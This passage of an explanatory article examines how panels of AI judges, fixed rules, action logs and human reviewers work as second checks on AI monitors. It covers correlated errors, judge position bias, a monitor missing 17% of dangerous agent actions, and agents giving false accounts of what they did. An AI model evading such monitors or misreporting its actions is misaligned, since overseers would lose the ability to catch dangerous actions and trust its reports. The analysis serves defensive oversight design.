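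Liu's results fit this explanation. When all four models agreed, they were right 99.5% of the time on one set of mathematics problems, but only 77% on graduate-level science and 70% on a broad multiple-choice test. Some of the shared science errors came from a convention that every model applied, such as giving a quantity in the usual textbook unit when the question required another.

Using models from different families also helped. The error correlation was 0.68 between repeated answers from one model, 0.52 between models in the same family and 0.47 between models from different families. *FORUM* (2026) found a similar pattern when models located objects in images. Combining models from three families improved accuracy by 5.4 points over the average member, while combining three models from one family improved it by 2.5 points.

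Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from what they compare the panel with. Liu's panel beat one model asked repeatedly, but Liu says that a vote doesn't beat the strongest member when the members' abilities are very unequal. Donghwan Kim's *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) compared the majority vote with the best member in every possible group of three from pools of 20 to 30 models. The majority won in 10% of groups on one benchmark, 5% on another and 0.6% on a third. But a designer has to find out which member is best before using it alone, and *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) reports that one of the best judges for one task was among the worst for another. A plain average of all judges scored 0.58 on one task, below the best judge's 0.63, but a system that chose judges separately for each item beat both.

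Choosing dissimilar models for a panel brings modest gains in accuracy. Tieman and Markou tested whether a file-compression program could find such models in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026). Two models' answers share structure if they compress much better together than separately. Panels of five models chosen for low overlap gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other equally capable panels. Li and colleagues improved both accuracy and diversity by replacing one or two of a panel's most accurate models with weaker ones that made different mistakes.

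Weaker models, however, often disagree with a strong judge that is right. Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of only 0.07 between the newest models and smaller ones that anyone can download, which were right about 66% of the time. If such a model agreed with a strong judge, the chance that the verdict was wrong would be about 5.5%, nearly as low as if a second strong judge had agreed. But the weak model would disagree in 35% of cases, and the strong judge would be right in almost nine-tenths of those, so most blocks would be mistakes if every disagreement blocked an action.

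Panels can still be useful when one kind of error matters much more than the other. In *Vibe Coding on Trial* (Ullah and Serwadda, 2026), a panel accepted an AI-written database query only if every member judged it correct. Small panels of strong models accepted fewer wrong queries while passing many good ones, but the results depended heavily on which models were on the panel.

### Choosing a different kind of check

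Another model is only one possible source of a second opinion. The alternatives differ in which errors they share with the first model.

| Second signal | Errors it tends to share | Errors it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Same model asked again | Misconceptions, biases, misleading input | Random slips |
| Another model | Common misconceptions, misleading input | Quirks of one model's training |
| Fixed rule or test | A misunderstanding of the task by its author | Violations of a condition it checks directly |
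| Record of what the system did | Gaps in what the software recorded | False or mistaken accounts of an action |
| Human reviewer | Incomplete evidence, the model's own verdict | Missing context |

Asking the same model again is easy, but its errors are the most similar. In the study of small models, repeated estimates scattered independently around each model's average answer, so combining them would remove the scatter but not the error in the average. Changing the question slightly is more informative. Awuni and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers a judge was comparing, and 55% of the verdicts reversed. Random guessing would reverse half of them, so the judges were partly choosing by position. A verdict that changes with the order should not trigger an intervention, and a stable one may still be wrong.

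A crude fixed rule, which has no training data in common with an AI model, can add as much protection as a sophisticated second model. Suppose an AI check misses 17% of dangerous actions, as Claude Code's auto mode did in one of Anthropic's tests, and either of two checks can block an action. Adding an equally good model with an error correlation of 0.56 would reduce the misses to about 11%. A rule that blocked just 37% of dangerous actions would do as well, if it caught the actions the model missed as often as it caught others. Simple rules probably catch obvious cases that the model would have caught anyway, so a real rule might need to block more than 37%.

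Testing the result is better still when the correct result is known. Ullah and Serwadda counted a query as correct only if it gave the same results as a human-written query on ten databases. A developer asking for a new query usually has no human-written query to compare it with, but can still test that it doesn't delete anything or return impossible values.

With a record of what a system did, reviewers don't have to rely on the model's description of it. Liu applied this idea to programs written by several models, running them on the same inputs and comparing the outputs. When all the programs behaved identically, they passed separate tests 95% of the time, compared with 53% when their behavior differed. Programs that behave identically can still be wrong, as in the remaining 5% of cases, for instance if every model misread the task. For an agent already at work, the record should come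 from software the agent can't alter, such as the database's own log.

Human reviewers bring knowledge that models lack, and Kohli's data suggest that human errors overlap less than model errors do. Ten human annotators provided 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, roughly twice the figure for nine models. But the comparison favours people because Kohli defined the correct answer as the majority view of 100 annotators, so a mistake that most people make would count as correct.

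The advantage disappears if the reviewer defers to the model. Suppose a person and a model are each wrong 10% of the time, and the person accepts the model's verdict without checking in half of all cases. Both are then wrong in 5.5% of cases, the same rate as for two models whose error correlation is 0.5. People can defer much more than this, as Anthropic's paid testers did when they approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. But the school officials in Baltimore County, who were asked to judge an image for themselves, did overrule the gun detector.

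Reviewers can avoid some of this by recording their own verdict before they see the model's, much as Liu's models solved each problem without seeing one another's work. People can also check a panel's general tendencies instead of every decision. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) compared the scores of three AI judges from different companies with 300 scores from medical experts. The judges agreed closely with one another but were consistently stricter than the experts, a bias that their agreement could not have revealed. The researchers therefore used the experts' scores to correct the judges' scores.

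Neither people nor AI models can recover information missing from the evidence. If a camera image is too blurred to distinguish a gun from a bag of crisps, sending it to five more models adds very little. A second camera angle would help more, even if the same model analyzed both images.
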